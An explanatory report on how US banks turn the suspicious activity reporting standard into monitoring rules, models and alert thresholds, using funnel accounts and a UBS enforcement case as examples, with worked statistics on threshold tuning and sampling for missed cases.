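# Who defines suspicious activity when banks use AI to detect money laundering

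## What must a bank report as suspicious, and how does it find it?

Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income, usually by passing them through accounts, companies and countries until their origin is hard to trace. Most governments require banks to help detect it. The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. Banks comply with it mainly by filing two kinds of report, according to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of that agency's manual for bank examiners. A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash. Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes judgement. In it, the bank confidentially tells the government about a transaction that may be related to crime. Many other countries call this a suspicious transaction report.

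A large bank handles too many payments for its staff to look at each one, so software selects a small share for people to review. Some of that software applies rules that people wrote, and some applies patterns that a statistical model extracted from earlier decisions. A bank doesn't need proof of a crime to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), and it often never learns whether a crime occurred. As a result, whoever sets the rules, or picks the outcome that a model learns to predict, largely decides what counts as suspicious.

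The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes and enforces the BSA rules and receives the SARs. Four federal supervisors examine banks and credit unions: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. FinCEN (2026) names them in a proposal to rewrite the rules on anti-money laundering (AML) programs, which are the policies, systems and staff that each institution must have to counter money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards and evaluates countries against them. Its assessors visited the United States in March 2026, according to FATF (2026).

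### The legal test

The federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, as published in the continuously updated online eCFR, requires a bank to report certain transactions conducted or attempted through it. The bank must report a transaction if it involves at least $5,000, alone or added to others, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that it fits one of three descriptions. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank that had the facts in its files but drew no conclusion from them can still break the rule.

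The first category covers funds that come from illegal activity, and transactions meant to hide or disguise such funds as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a reporting requirement. Suppose a company tells its bank that a bookkeeper has been stealing from it, and a week later the bookkeeper moves $40,000 from a personal account into one in a cousin's name. The bank has no proof that the $40,000 was stolen, but it has reason to suspect that it was.

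Banks must also report attempts to evade the BSA itself. For example, a customer with $28,000 in cash might deposit $9,500 on Monday, $9,500 on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday so that no day's total triggers a currency report. Bankers call this structuring. The amounts alone don't show that a customer is evading the report, since a restaurant that deposits about $9,000 every Monday may just be depositing its usual takings. Federal regulators published answers to common questions about SARs in October 2025, and according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), a bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the currency report.

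The third limb needs no link to any particular crime. It covers a transaction that has "no business or apparent lawful purpose", or that would be unusual for that customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. Suppose a dental practice whose income comes from patients and insurers receives $60,000 from a freight company abroad and sends nearly all of it to a third country the next day. Those transfers are out of character for the practice, but if the dentist has just sold a boat for a relative overseas and can produce the papers, the bank has a reasonable explanation and no duty to report.

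The regulation doesn't list normal transactions for, say, dentists, so the bank has to decide what to expect based on the customer's work, wealth and country, and on how similar customers behave. A customer's own history is not enough. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the joint examination manual that bank supervisors publish through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), gives the example of a check-cashing shop. Such a shop should be withdrawing currency to pay its customers, so one that has always deposited large sums of currency is unusual even though its behavior hasn't changed.

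The expectation also depends on whether the bank's customer records are accurate. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), an enforcement order against the US broker-dealer UBS Financial Services, describes a customer whom the firm had recorded as a professor at an American institution and rated low risk. In 2013 the professor moved to Russia to join a university supported by the Russian government. Between 2014 and 2022 more than $2 million arrived from an account in the professor's own name at a bank in Russia. Two of the wires raised alerts because of the country, and reviewers closed both without looking into the public reporting on the new job. The wires looked much the same for eight years, but the firm filed a SAR only after it updated the profile during a 2022 review of its Russia-related customers.

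The test varies slightly by institution. For broker-dealers, it has a fourth criterion, which covers use of the firm to facilitate criminal activity. For money services businesses, such as money transmitters, the reporting threshold is $2,000 instead of $5,000, according to eCFR. Banks must also report suspected crimes by insiders at any amount, and suspected crimes of $25,000 or more even when they cannot name a suspect. They may report anything else they believe is relevant to a possible violation, and federal law protects them from civil liability when they do, so an unnecessary report is legally safer than a missing one.

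FFIEC tells examiners that banks have no obligation to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, which is the job of law enforcement. It calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment".

### One payment, from data feed to report

The UBS order shows the monitoring process in more detail than a manual can. UBS Financial Services is a broker-dealer, but the steps match those that FFIEC describes for banks. One of its customers was a Venezuelan financial institution, and the example here is a wire into that customer's account.

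No one can judge the wire until a record of it reaches the monitoring process, and operations and technology staff determine which details that record includes. At UBS, the process for foreign-currency wires was then largely manual. Several employees worked through a dozen steps, querying four separate systems and pasting the results into an Excel file. If a field was lost along the way, everyone later in the process had to work without it.

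The scenario, a rule that looks for a pattern, comes next. Code in the spreadsheet picked out any household whose accounts had foreign-currency wires totaling more than the equivalent of $300,000 within one month. Management chooses this figure, called the threshold. At a bank, FFIEC expects senior management or the BSA officer, whom the bank designates to run its BSA compliance, to approve changes to the monitoring system. The code at UBS had undercounted the totals for about two years, so hundreds of transactions that should have raised alerts did not. The firm examined the Venezuelan customer's wires in a lookback, a later review of transactions that it had failed to monitor properly at the time.

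An alert is a software flag that activity needs review. It means very little by itself, because an inheritance or the sale of a house can trigger one. A reviewer then decides whether to close the alert or escalate it, a decision called the disposition. In this case the reviewer escalated the alert, mainly because the record did not show who had sent the money.

Escalation opens a case for an investigator, who can look through the customer's accounts and due diligence file, search the news, and question colleagues or the customer. In September 2026 FinCEN and the four supervisors confirmed in a joint statement that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, provided it does not reveal a SAR (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Some banks had worried that asking would breach the secrecy of SARs. The UBS investigator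 noted that the account posed heightened risks and asked the branch for the sender's identity. The branch did not answer, the investigator never obtained the name, and the lookback ended without any SARs.

If the investigator had recommended filing, the case would have gone to a final decision maker, which is one person at some banks and a committee at others. Compliance staff would then have ticked the categories of activity on the form and written a narrative of what looked wrong and why. They would have sent the form to FinCEN electronically. After filing, the bank notifies its board and keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years, and nobody may tell the customer about the report.

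A bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of "initial detection" of facts that may justify one, or within 60 if it has no suspect to name. For something urgent, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Under FFIEC's reading, the filing period starts when someone has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious within the meaning of the rule, not when the software raises the alert. An alert can therefore wait in a queue for weeks before the period begins. FFIEC expects banks to finish the review in a "reasonable period of time", which depends on the facts and on the bank's own procedures.

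Banks can also learn of possible suspicious activity without software, such as from a teller who notices something or from a grand jury subpoena. A subpoena should prompt the bank to look at the account but does not by itself require a SAR. In a small bank one employee may do nearly all of these jobs, while a large bank may have a department for each.

### Rules, trained models and language models

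The UBS test of $300,000 in a month is a fixed rule. Somebody chose the pattern and the number, and the software applies them the same way every time. FFIEC gives other examples, such as rules that flag cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or repeated amounts of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Banks can apply one rule to all retail customers and a tighter one to a subset. Many rules come ready-made from software vendors, who build them around typologies, the known methods of laundering money. Anyone can see why a fixed rule fired, but the rule misses activity that stays outside its limits. For example, a filter for structuring that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day will miss most structuring, because people who structure transactions aim to stay under $10,000.

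A trained statistical model learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules that people write. Developers give it many details of each case, such as amounts, countries and the age of the account, along with a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as "a SAR was filed". The model finds the combination of details that best separates cases with that outcome from the rest, then gives each new case a score. People still choose the score above which an alert appears, but this threshold is harder to interpret than a sum of money.

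The FFIEC manual has a broader category of "intelligent systems", which adapt over time and compare a customer's activity with their past activity or with that of a peer group. Some of these systems learn from labels. Others only measure how far a customer departs from similar customers, so they flag unusual customers, many of whom are honest.

Banks usually use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after an alert has been raised. The model can read the customer's file, the transactions and any news coverage, then write a summary for the reviewer, draft the narrative of a SAR, or recommend closing the alert. FFIEC's description of automated monitoring covers rules and intelligent systems but not this use. Mistakes at this stage are easier to trace because the alert leaves a record that someone could reopen. A payment missed by a rule or a scoring model produces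 no alert, so no person ever sees it.

A single bank can use all of these on the same payment. A rule raises the alert, a trained model ranks it against the others in the queue, a language model writes it up, and a person signs off. This makes it harder to tell who decided that the payment was suspicious, even though one person signed.

### Findings and enforcement actions

Supervisors can object to a bank's monitoring through an examination finding or an enforcement action. An examination finding is a criticism that examiners record after reviewing the bank's program. The bank has to fix the problem, but the finding normally stays between the bank and its supervisor. An enforcement action is a formal legal step, such as a consent order, often with a fine, and the agency usually publishes it. Most of what outsiders know about monitoring systems comes from enforcement actions, and therefore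 from cases of serious failure.

During a 2020 examination, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, asked UBS a question that led the firm to return to its undercounted wires and begin the lookback. In August 2026, FinCEN issued an order in which UBS admitted the facts, and imposed a $125 million penalty. Morrison Foerster describes the penalty as the largest FinCEN has imposed on a broker-dealer for BSA violations.

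Examiners give a single decision much less weight in an ordinary examination. FFIEC directs them to judge whether the bank has an effective process for deciding when to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If a bank followed its procedures and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise that decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changes that would give banks even more discretion. Under the proposal, as summarized in FinCEN (2026), once a bank had properly established its program, its supervisors could bring certain actions only for the most serious deficiencies in how it ran that program, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. FinCEN writes in the proposal that institutions are best placed to evaluate their own risks, and that examiners should not substitute their own judgement for the institution's.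 The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other supervisors in April, issued a similar proposal in July.

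## Who turns the legal standard into rules a computer can run?

The $5,000 minimum is the only number in the SAR regulation that a programmer could use directly. The rest of the test depends on what the bank suspects, what a customer would normally do and whether a transaction has a lawful purpose, none of which banks store as a field in a database. Officials describe how criminals move money, software vendors and bank staff turn those descriptions into detection scenarios, and technology staff determine which payments those scenarios check.

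Public records show most of the steps by which one laundering method, the funnel account, becomes a rule a computer can run. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014) defines a funnel account as one that receives multiple cash deposits in one area, often below the reporting threshold, with the money withdrawn in a different area soon afterwards. In FinCEN's example, a produce company operates locally in Southern California, but its account receives small cash deposits at branches in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis, then pays a leather goods business or a textile manufacturer in China. The cash in this scheme comes from drug sales. A broker uses it to buy goods, ships them to Mexico and sells them there, which gives the traffickers pesos that appear to come from an honest source.

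### Where official typologies and red flags come from

FATF sets the most general requirements. A research paper hosted by Swift, the interbank payment messaging network, describes how FATF's member states turned its Recommendations into national laws and how bank monitoring developed from those laws. FATF also publishes studies of typologies, as do national financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive suspicious transaction reports (FinCEN in the United States).

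FinCEN's broadest categories are its national priorities, which include fraud and cybercrime. By law, the Treasury must consult the Attorney General, financial regulators and national security agencies on the priorities and update them at least every four years. FinCEN issued the first list on June 30, 2021, and still cited it in its April 2026 proposal. Banks have had little legal reason to act on the list. According to ABA Banking Journal (2021), the agencies planned to revise their rules within six months and would not examine banks on the priorities until the revised rules took effect. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement that banks include the priorities in their risk assessments was still only a proposal in October 2026.

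Advisories and alerts are more specific. Most describe a typology and list red flags, the observable signs that may point to it. FinCEN tells banks on its *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* page that they "may use" this material to improve their monitoring systems. That leaves each bank to decide whether a new red flag needs a new scenario.

FinCEN revises typologies at irregular intervals. It warned about funnel accounts in 2011 and 2012, after Mexico restricted deposits of dollar cash, and updated the warning in May 2014 when reports showed criminals using the accounts to buy goods. It also issued red flags for human trafficking in 2014 and supplemented them six years later, adding funnel accounts and three other methods, according to regalert.today's *Supplemental Advisory on Identifying and Reporting Human Trafficking and Related Activity* (2020). It issued an alert on cryptocurrency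 investment scams in September 2023 and a successor three years later.

New subjects can arrive much faster, and the government in power influences which ones. Between July and September 2026, FinCEN published two alerts, on student aid fraud and scam centers, and two analyses, on scam centers and health care fraud. At the end of October it added an alert on certain cross-border payments and a notice on the misuse of charities, to support anti-fraud measures that the Treasury Secretary was announcing in Minnesota, as reported in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026). A bank that reviews its scenarios once a year would have had six new documents from those four months to consider.

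Police and banks help write the red flags. For the trafficking guidance, FinCEN (2014) worked with law enforcement, non-governmental organizations and the financial industry. For the scam alert, FinCEN (2023) used bank reports, public sources and information from law enforcement, and consulted law enforcement on the list of indicators. FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary information-sharing program, brought together financial institutions, digital asset firms and law enforcement in November 2026 to discuss scam centers, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Hosts Public-Private Exchange Event to Combat Transnational Scam Centers* (2026).

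Banks also shape the rules indirectly. FinCEN (2010) took its red flags for trade-based laundering, which moves criminal money by buying and selling goods, from activity that institutions had described in SARs. Banks' own judgments about what was suspicious therefore became official guidance. FinCEN also asks banks to put a key term in each related SAR, such as "Funnel Account", so that it can find the reports later, and this affects the statistics. In September 2026 FinCEN counted 33,904 reports about suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, filed since the 2023 alert and covering about $12.7 billion. According to Sumsub (2026), a seller of identity-checking software, FinCEN cautions that the increase may partly reflect wider use of the search terms from that alert.

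### How a funnel account becomes a scenario

Vendors are often the first to restate an official typology in terms closer to software. Nine months after FinCEN's 2014 update, the monitoring-software company Verafin published a blog post by Hutchings (2015), *12 Red Flags for “Funnel Accounts” Used to Launder Money*. FinCEN had listed six. The post also connected funnel accounts with human trafficking, citing warnings from regulators and police, more than five years before FinCEN's supplement did so. Vendors seldom publish their scenario libraries, and this post isn't one. But a vendor sells the same library to many banks, so one product team's reading of "multiple cash deposits" can determine which customers get flagged at all of them. Some banks run the library with few changes, as TD Bank did.

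A bank should decide which scenarios to turn on based on its risk assessment, which describes the customers, products and places that expose it to laundering. In a footnote to the 2014 advisory, FinCEN notes that credit unions without a national presence may still be vulnerable to funnel accounts if they take part in shared branching, which lets members use other credit unions' branches. If compliance staff at a credit union with branches in only one state overlook shared branching in the risk assessment, they might conclude that it can't host a funnel account because nobody can deposit cash for it in another state. They may then leave the vendor's scenario turned off.

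Compliance staff then have to put numbers into FinCEN's definition, which refers to "multiple" deposits, a "different geographic area" and "little time" before the withdrawal. The advisory gives no figure for any of these, so staff have to decide how many deposits over how many days are enough, and whether a branch two counties away is in a different area. This is hard because many honest businesses move money in a similar way. For example, a trucking company whose drivers deposit their takings along the route also makes small cash deposits far from home, and may spend the money at home the same week.

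The scenario also depends on transaction codes, the short labels a bank's systems attach to each account entry to show whether it was a cash deposit, a check, a wire or another type of transaction. Technology staff assign the codes and map them into the monitoring software. If the credit union's system books cash taken at a partner's counter under a general code for incoming credits, a scenario that adds up cash deposits will miss the produce company's money from Chicago. If the data feed includes the branch that holds the account but not the one that took the cash, every deposit will appear to be local. In either case, compliance staff might never receive an alert, even with well-chosen thresholds.

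The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), in *Automated Transaction Monitoring* (2021), tells institutions to appoint employees who make sure that customer segments and transaction codes are mapped into the monitoring system. The compliance officer, the money laundering reporting officer or senior management should approve changes to the system. This approval process depends on people recognizing when they are making a change. A developer who creates a code for a new type of deposit may see it as bookkeeping and not realize that it alters what the bank monitors.

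### What gets lost in a query

Staff can turn only some of FinCEN's red flags for funnel accounts into queries, and even those lose something.

| Red flag in the 2014 advisory | What a query can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits under $10,000 outside the account's home region | Number, size and place of cash deposits | Whether the customer has a reason to take cash there |
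| Payments that seem unrelated to the stated business | Whether the payee is new, or in another industry | Whether the business has a use for what it bought |
| Payments that pass through a Mexican bank's US account | Which bank received the payment | Whether the company trades with Mexico |
| A depositor who knows little about the business or the cash | Nothing, unless a teller makes a record | The conversation |
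| Different handwriting on the signature and payee lines of a check | Nothing in ordinary payment data | The look of the check |

The largest loss in turning the legal standard into rules concerns purpose. "No apparent business purpose" is a conclusion that someone reaches after thinking about a customer, and a payment record doesn't contain it. A programmer has to use facts that often accompany a lack of purpose, such as many deposits, long distances, quick withdrawals or unfamiliar payees. Rules based on these facts flag some legitimate payments and miss some suspicious ones. A query that compares industries would flag the produce company's payment even if the company had bought leather gloves for its warehouse. A scenario that counts cash deposits would miss the dental practice that passed on a freight company's $60,000.

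The query also changes the order of the legal test, in which the bank examines the facts before it judges the transaction. A scenario runs before anyone has examined the facts, so its pattern determines which customers' explanations the bank will consider. FinCEN warned in the same advisory that "No one activity by itself" clearly indicates trade-based laundering. It told banks to weigh red flags together and against the customer's expected activity. A scenario can require several conditions at once, but only conditions that exist as data, and each added condition excludes some real cases along with the false alarms.

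How much gets lost depends partly on how officials write the red flags. Those in the July 2026 alert on student aid fraud are already close to queries. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), they include new accounts funded solely by student aid refunds, and several accounts opened online within a short time that each receive one refund. The 2023 scam alert is more mixed. A bank can search for a customer who takes out a home equity loan and wires the money to a cryptocurrency exchange, or for a few small transfers to an exchange followed by large wires to companies the customer has never paid before. It can't easily search for a customer who "appears distressed or anxious", or who mentions an investment tip from a stranger online. An employee has to talk to the customer to notice those signs, and someone who banks through an app may never speak to an employee.

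### How a typology ends up with no scenario

A coverage assessment is meant to reveal such gaps. Staff list the typologies and red flags that matter to the bank, then record which scenario covers each one and which products and transaction types that scenario monitors. The entry for funnel accounts might list one scenario for cash deposits at the bank's own branches and none for deposits at shared counters.

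Matching typologies to scenarios is harder with a trained model, which has no written scenarios. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes an alternative in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published in August 2025. Staff first map each typology to features, the individual pieces of data that go into the model, such as the distance between a deposit and the customer's home branch. Then they examine what the model flagged and label the kinds of risk it found. The second step matters because a model can give a feature almost no weight, so a map of the inputs alone would show funnel accounts as covered even if the model never flagged one.

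A typology can have no scenario for ordinary reasons. The risk assessment may have ruled it out, as at the credit union. FinCEN may have published it after the last review. Its red flags may depend on things only a teller can notice, in which case staff training may be the right control and the lack of a scenario is reasonable. Or the bank may have retired the scenario because it produced few useful alerts.

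A wrong transaction code is worse, because the assessment will show that a scenario exists even though it monitors nothing, and reading the inventory won't reveal the problem. CBUAE asks institutions to look for gaps in coverage before they put new parameters into use, and to test the whole process before and after launch. One such test is to send fake deposits for a made-up produce company through the bank's systems and check whether they trigger an alert.

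The Wolfsberg Group thinks banks already spend too much effort on coverage. In its July 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the group complains that banks keep extending their lists of red flags and typologies to satisfy supervisors, even where their own data show that the monitoring leads to few or no escalations. It wants banks to concentrate on risks that have materialized and stop routines that produce little. As evidence that volume is a poor measure, it cites Germany's financial intelligence unit, which received 337,186 reports in 2022 and forwarded 15.3% of them to law enforcement. According to feedback on the forwarded reports, 95% of the resulting cases closed without prosecution.

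These figures support the complaint about volume, but they can't show which typologies a bank could safely stop monitoring, because a case may close when the suspect is abroad or the police are busy. A low number of escalations is also ambiguous. If the funnel-account scenario reads the wrong branch field, it will produce no alerts, and the bank will appear to have no funnel accounts. The Group partly allows for this in a footnote, which recommends regular testing of whatever a bank has stopped monitoring. That condition deserves more prominence, because a bank that drops a scenario has few other ways to learn that dropping it was a mistake.

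### Should banks monitor behavior or keep fixed scenarios?

More broadly, the Wolfsberg Group proposes treating transaction monitoring as one part of "monitoring for suspicious activity", which also covers how customers behave and who they are. It argues that published risk indicators describe either theoretical patterns or generalities that "may not be translated easily into actionable items". It therefore says banks should add other data where the risk justifies it, such as customers' devices and internet addresses, company ownership and connections between accounts. It also says they should group customers by what they currently do, because the details customers gave when opening an account go out of date.

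Funnel accounts show why linking accounts could help. FinCEN reported in 2014 that money from several funnel accounts sometimes goes into a single account, where someone withdraws it. A bank that runs a scenario on one account at a time might find nothing unusual in any of them. If it links the accounts and finds that someone controls them all from the same device, it has a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on the number of deposits.

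Scams are a similar case. FinCEN's September 2026 analysis found that victims often empty their checking and savings accounts first, then sell investments and draw on retirement accounts, then borrow against their homes and on credit cards, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026). Banks and other depository institutions reported about $6.4 billion of the suspected activity and often saw these earlier steps. Each step is lawful and common. The sequence should worry the bank, although someone buying a house may also empty a savings account, sell investments and borrow a large sum in the same month. The bank therefore still has to know who received the money, and sometimes has to ask why.

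There is also a good case for keeping fixed scenarios, and the Wolfsberg Group accepts much of it. In Part II it describes rules as effective for well-defined risks and easier to interpret and explain, and recommends combining them with trained models. It calls the trigger of a rule-based alert clear but "blunt". When an alert comes from many features, someone has to explain the combination before the analyst can start.

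Fixed scenarios are also easy to test. Staff can rerun last year's transactions with one figure changed and list exactly which accounts would have gained or lost an alert. If a compliance officer and an examiner disagree about the funnel-account rule, they can debate a specific threshold, such as whether two counties away is far enough. By contrast, retraining a model can change its scores for thousands of customers at once, including many unconnected to the laundering pattern that prompted the change.

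Criminals can read FinCEN's red flags as easily as banks can. The Wolfsberg Group notes that criminals adapt their schemes in response, so a rule that stays close to a published list may catch fewer of them over time. The group wants banks to add new typologies quickly and drop ineffective ones, and says new models take months instead of weeks to introduce because internal reviews overlap. But a bank would discover a bad transaction code in some of those reviews, so a bank that shortens them needs another way to check its data.

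The Group also suggests that authorities and banks jointly define a standard set of features that have proved useful in detecting financial crime, and share it without revealing customers' data. At present, FinCEN can describe a funnel account in words, but each bank or its vendor decides what to measure. Under this proposal, public officials would help choose the measurements.

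## How is an alert threshold chosen, and what does it miss?

Once staff have decided what a scenario will measure, the bank has to choose the number that triggers an alert. US regulations don't set one. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* calls it a "discretionary dollar threshold" and says management should be able to explain its choice. Banks usually set the number by tuning, which means adjusting thresholds or customer groupings based on test results. A hypothetical bank that monitors monthly cash deposits illustrates this.

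### From a group of customers to a number

The bank first sorts its customers into segments whose members ordinarily behave alike. A grocery may deposit more cash in a week than a law firm does in a year, so a single threshold would flag the grocery constantly and the law firm almost never. Analysts can segment by industry, size, product or risk rating. Suppose they put 51,200 small shops and restaurants into one segment.

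Thresholds are unstable in very small segments. The top 5% of a group of 40 customers is two customers, so one new account can shift the threshold. Segments can also hide laundering, because if many of the car washes in a segment launder cash, their deposits will look normal next to each other.

Next, the analysts plot how much cash each customer deposited in each month. Most of these customer-months have small totals, with a long tail of much larger ones. They then choose a starting percentile. If they choose the 96th, they set the threshold at the amount that 96% of customer-months fall below, say $40,000. The scenario will then raise about 2,000 alerts a month. The percentile determines that number before anyone has looked at a customer. It would flag about 4% of customer-months whether everyone in the segment was honest or a fifth of the customers were laundering money.

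Some banks measure distance from typical behavior in standard deviations, which describe how spread out the amounts are. *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios*, a 2013 paper from the consulting firm Protiviti, describes moving thresholds up and down by multiples of the standard deviation. But a few customers with very large deposits can inflate the standard deviation and raise the threshold for everyone else.

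Analysts then test the starting threshold, preferably in a copy of the monitoring system. In above-the-line testing, they raise it and check which alerts the bank would lose. In below-the-line testing, they lower it and have investigators review the extra alerts as if they were real. The starting threshold may be too high if the extra alerts include activity that the bank should report, and too low if the alerts just above it never do.

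Protiviti's most important check is whether a new threshold would have missed any suspicious activity reports (SARs) the bank has already filed. This is a good test of a higher threshold but a poor test of the current one, because activity below the current threshold had little chance of becoming a SAR.

Finally, staff change the threshold, record why, and get the change approved. New York's rule on transaction monitoring, as reproduced by Justia, requires banks to document each scenario's "underlying assumptions, parameters, and thresholds". Banks in Germany usually repeat the process every year, according to Deloitte's 2024 paper *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, and the UAE's central bank tells institutions there to aim for a review at least once a year.

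The person who approves an alert threshold may have had little part in calculating it. At one regional bank, Protiviti says, its consultants selected the scenarios to test and wrote the scripts that identified new threshold values.

### Why a better yield can mean fewer reports

Banks often judge a scenario by its alert yield, the share of alerts that lead to a SAR. Suppose the 2,000 monthly alerts at the invented bank produce 76 SARs, a yield of 3.8%. An analyst notices that 800 of the alerts come from customers who deposited between $40,000 and $50,000, and that only 2% of those alerts lead to a SAR. The analyst proposes raising the threshold to $50,000.

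The change removes 800 alerts a month, 2% of which would have led to SARs. The remaining 1,200 alerts produce 60 SARs, so the scenario's yield rises to 5%, which looks like an improvement. But the government receives 16 fewer SARs a month, or 192 a year, unless something else at the bank flags the same customers.

Another rule might still flag some of the 16 customers that a higher threshold would miss. Deloitte points out that several rules can target the same typology, so analysts shouldn't adjust one in isolation. If another rule already flags 10 of the 16, the bank would miss only six. But if the bank raises both thresholds in the same year, and analysts test each change on the assumption that the other rule won't change, the bank could miss all 16.

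Yield doesn't measure missed cases because it is calculated only from alerts. Two banks could have the same yield, each filing 60 SARs from 1,200 alerts, while one missed 10 reportable cases and the other missed 500. Protiviti therefore warns against tuning on the alert-to-SAR ratio alone. Abrigo, a software vendor, tells banks that some false positives are necessary, because if every alert became a SAR, the system might be failing to flag other suspicious activity.

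The number of SARs isn't a reliable guide either. FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* says the agencies have no SAR quotas and tells examiners not to criticize a bank solely for filing fewer than its peers. A drop from 76 reports to 60 therefore proves nothing by itself. To find out what it is missing, the bank has to look at customers it didn't flag.

### What an empty sample can prove

With the threshold at $50,000, the scenario leaves 50,000 customer-months unflagged every month, including the 16 cases that the bank has just stopped catching. If the bank reviews a random sample of 300 unflagged customer-months, there is about a 91% chance that the sample will contain none of those cases, so finding nothing suspicious would not show that the threshold is safe.

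If a share *p* of the unflagged customer-months is reportable, each one picked at random has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. When a sample contains no reportable cases, 3 divided by the sample size approximates this limit, here 3/300. At 95% confidence, then, up to about 1% of the 50,000 unflagged customer-months, or 500, may be reportable even though the sample contained none.

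This is an upper limit, and the true number could be 16 or zero. If the reviewers had found one suspicious case, the best estimate would be about 167 in the whole group, and the upper limit would rise to nearly 800.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognize every reportable case they see. If they recognize only 60%, the bank must divide the bound by 0.6, which raises it from 500 to about 830. The table shows both versions, along with the time needed if each review takes 45 minutes. That is the upper end of the illustrative range of 30 to 45 minutes per alert in *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, an article by the software vendor Sanction Scanner.

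| Random sample in which nothing is found | Cases that may remain if reviewers recognize all of them | Cases that may remain if reviewers recognize 60% | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,500 | about 2,500 | 75 hours |
| 300 | about 500 | about 830 | 225 hours |
| 1,000 | about 150 | about 250 | 750 hours |
| 3,000 | about 50 | about 83 | 2,250 hours |

To be 95% confident of detecting a problem as small as the 16 lost cases, the bank would need to review more than 8,000 customer-months, even if its reviewers made no mistakes.

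Banks seldom know how accurate their reviewers are. A bank can test them by mixing unmarked, previously reported cases into the sample and counting how many they recognize as suspicious. It also helps if reviewers don't know which cases come from below the line, since someone who expects to find nothing may look less carefully. Deloitte says banks also have to keep the wish to hold down costs from influencing reviewers' judgments, because a suspicious case below the line is a reason to lower the threshold, which means more alerts and more staff.

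The bank can find more reportable cases with 300 reviews by sampling only the band between $40,000 and $50,000. Because 2% of that band is reportable, the sample would contain about six cases. Below-the-line tests usually concentrate on such a band, so they don't measure what the bank misses in the other 49,200 customer-months. For example, they would miss someone who spreads cash across ten accounts at $9,000 a month each, because every account is far below the line. To measure both kinds of miss, a bank needs a targeted sample near the threshold and a random one from everywhere else.

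Examiners can test a bank's monitoring without starting from its alert threshold. The FFIEC tells them to pick customers, read two or three months of account statements and decide for themselves what looks unusual. Then they check whether the bank's system detected it. Because examiners choose these customers partly for their risk, the results can reveal a gap in the monitoring but can't show how often the system misses unusual activity across the whole bank.

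### Putting a price on a missed case

A low threshold uses up reviewers' time, and a high one misses cases. Deloitte expresses this trade-off as an expected cost, which looks like this with the letters slightly changed:

**Cost per customer-month = *p* × *M* × (1 − *D*) + *q* × *R* × *F***

*p* is the share of customer-months that are reportable, and *q* is the share that are not (Deloitte's table of terms appears to swap the two). *M* is the cost of missing a reportable case, and *D* is the share of reportable cases that the scenario catches. *R* is the cost of reviewing a false alert, and *F* is the share of non-reportable customer-months that the scenario flags. Raising the threshold lowers both *D* and *F*, so the cost of missed cases (the first half of the sum) rises and the cost of reviews (the second half) falls. The total is lowest at the threshold where a further small increase would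 add as much in missed cases as it saved in reviews.

A bank can estimate *R* from timesheets or case-system time stamps, plus a share of overheads, but published figures vary widely. Retail Banker International reports up to 22 hours per alert, including investigation, documentation and review, which is about 30 times the 45 minutes assumed above. Presumably that figure is for alerts that are fully investigated.

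*M* is much harder to estimate. Deloitte defines it as the financial effect of regulatory penalties and damage to the bank's reputation, and concludes that it can't recommend a sound way to estimate this. It suggests instead assuming that an existing threshold is about right and working backwards to *M*. At the invented bank, raising the threshold from $40,000 to $50,000 avoids 784 false alerts but misses 16 reportable cases, or 49 false alerts avoided for each case missed. If management considers that an even trade, it is valuing a missed case at 49 false alerts, or about 37 hours of a reviewer's time.

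The figure is useful because a manager can ask whether a missed case is really worth only 37 hours. It can't show that the threshold was right, because the calculation assumes it was, and Deloitte acknowledges that the method has "obvious weaknesses". If the bank originally set the threshold to fit its budget, the figure will only reflect that budget, even though it looks like an estimate of what a missed case is worth.

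*M* covers only costs to the bank, so the formula assigns no cost to a laundering scheme that nobody discovers. It also leaves out the fraud victims whose money went through the account. A bank that minimized this cost could still choose a higher threshold than the public would want.

### Should the number of reviewers affect the threshold?

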